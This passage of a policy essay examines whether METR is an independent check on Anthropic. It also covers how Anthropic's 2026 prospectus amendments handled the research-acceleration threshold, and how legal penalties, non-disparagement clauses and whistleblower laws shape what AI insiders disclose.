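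Critics also doubt that METR is independent. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff, Anthropic can withdraw its access, and some METR employees have close social ties to people at AI companies. An accountant with such ties would have to step aside. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR takes no payment for its reviews, but that AI companies give it access to models and let it use them for free.

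Those objections are serious, but METR published findings that embarrassed Anthropic just as the company was preparing to sell shares, which an evaluator controlled by the company would probably have avoided. The terms have also improved. Anthropic could have vetoed the October review, though it removed nothing. From 15 October, it gave six METR staff nearly the same access as its own risk team and had no veto over the publication of their risk analysis, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (roughly, "Anthropic gives six people from evaluator METR employee-like access"). Inspectors with that access are harder to mislead than the auditors in the White House accord, whom each company picks to check controls it designed itself.

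### How the prospectus changed in November

Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 2 November, added to its first prospectus that the company "may imminently meet" the threshold for AI significantly accelerating research. 杨 (2026) reports in *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛* (roughly, "Anthropic may soon reach the threshold for AI significantly accelerating research") that Anthropic had not found that any current model met the threshold, and said it had no plan to let Claude build its successors without meaningful human oversight. METR's assessment appeared on 5 November. Five days later, Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, based on its "overall rate of progress" and the models it expected to build rather than its current ones.

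The day before, it had published a technical report on its model Claude Mythos 5.2, in which it judged that the model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the research is heading.

The threat of lawsuits may explain the timing. Section 11 applies to the text as it stands when the registration takes effect, and Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) reached the SEC on 17 November, before that happened. The company could still correct earlier drafts. Its right to redact METR's assessment also gave it a chance to learn the findings before publication. Leaving a fact out of a prospectus is much riskier when an inspector is about to publish it. New data could also have changed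 the directors' minds during those weeks, and the dates alone can't show which explanation is correct.

Even so, the November sentence is the filing's best evidence of what the company believes. It gives the company's own expectation about a specific measure, whereas the sentence on extinction only reports that people have concerns. The admission could help Anthropic with some investors, who will read faster research as a sign that it is winning, though others may worry that the threshold will bring new safety restrictions that slow sales.

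### What a speaker loses by misstating a belief

The prospectus ranks first by what a company can lose, sworn testimony second and reports to inspectors third.

| Channel | What an accuser has to prove | Possible loss |
|---|---|---|
| Prospectus | An important statement was false or missing, usually without proof of intent | The buyers' losses, perhaps billions of dollars |
| Sworn testimony | The witness knew that an important statement was false | Up to five years in prison for the witness, under federal law |
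| Risk report checked by an inspector | Under California's SB 53, a false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk that wasn't a reasonable, good-faith mistake | Up to $1 million per violation, and a public contradiction |

Testimony ranks second, even though prison is worse for a witness than a fine is for a company, because prosecutors would find it very hard to prove what someone believed about AI years ago. Old emails don't belong in the ranking because their writers faced no penalty for exaggerating. The emails are useful mainly because their writers didn't expect the public to read them.

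The size of the penalty for false statements is a poor guide to which channel reveals most about catastrophic risk. When the penalty is heavy, lawyers choose sentences that nobody can prove false, such as Anthropic's sentence about "concerns". METR could impose almost no penalty, but it could ask for the numbers behind a claim and compare two versions of the same report. Silence toward an inspector is also easier to interpret than silence toward the public, because the inspector knows what records exist and can say which ones the company refused to share. The unravelling argument is therefore more likely to hold for inspectors.

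### Whether insiders can talk

Much of what outsiders know about AI companies' private views comes from former employees. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements never to criticize it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo refused, and said he had expected to lose about 85% of his family's wealth. After journalists reported the terms, Altman said he was embarrassed by them, and the company released most former employees from the promise. Anthropic acknowledged that July that some of its severance agreements contained similar clauses, and said it would not enforce them.

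Such clauses make a former employee's silence almost useless as evidence of whether they were alarmed. Suppose that without such a clause, half of alarmed employees would criticize the company after leaving, and so would 5% of the others. Silence then has a likelihood ratio of 0.5 / 0.95, or about 0.53, so an observer who started at even odds should put the chance that a silent former employee was alarmed at 34%. If a clause puts their shares at risk, so that only 5% of alarmed employees and 0.1% of the others speak, the ratio for silence rises to about 0.95 and the chance to 49%. Anyone who does speak becomes much more credible, with a ratio of 50 instead of 10, but the public hears from far fewer people.

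Whistleblower laws can lead more employees to report what their companies hide. Under SEC rules, companies may not stop employees from reporting suspected securities violations, and the agency can pay whistleblowers 10–30% of what it collects in large cases. An employee who knew that a prospectus hid a dangerous test result would therefore have protection and a financial motive to report it. The money may also attract weak or exaggerated claims, so investigators still have to check the documents.

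California's SB 53 protects employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of serious AI incidents. They can't be fired for reporting a specific and substantial danger to state or federal officials, or to certain people inside the company. Large developers must also give them an anonymous way to report internally and pass those reports to officers and directors at least every quarter, which will make it harder for directors to claim ignorance. But the law doesn't protect employees who take the same information to a newspaper, so most of these warnings will stay out of public view. From 2027, the state's attorney general must publish an anonymized summary of the reports each year.
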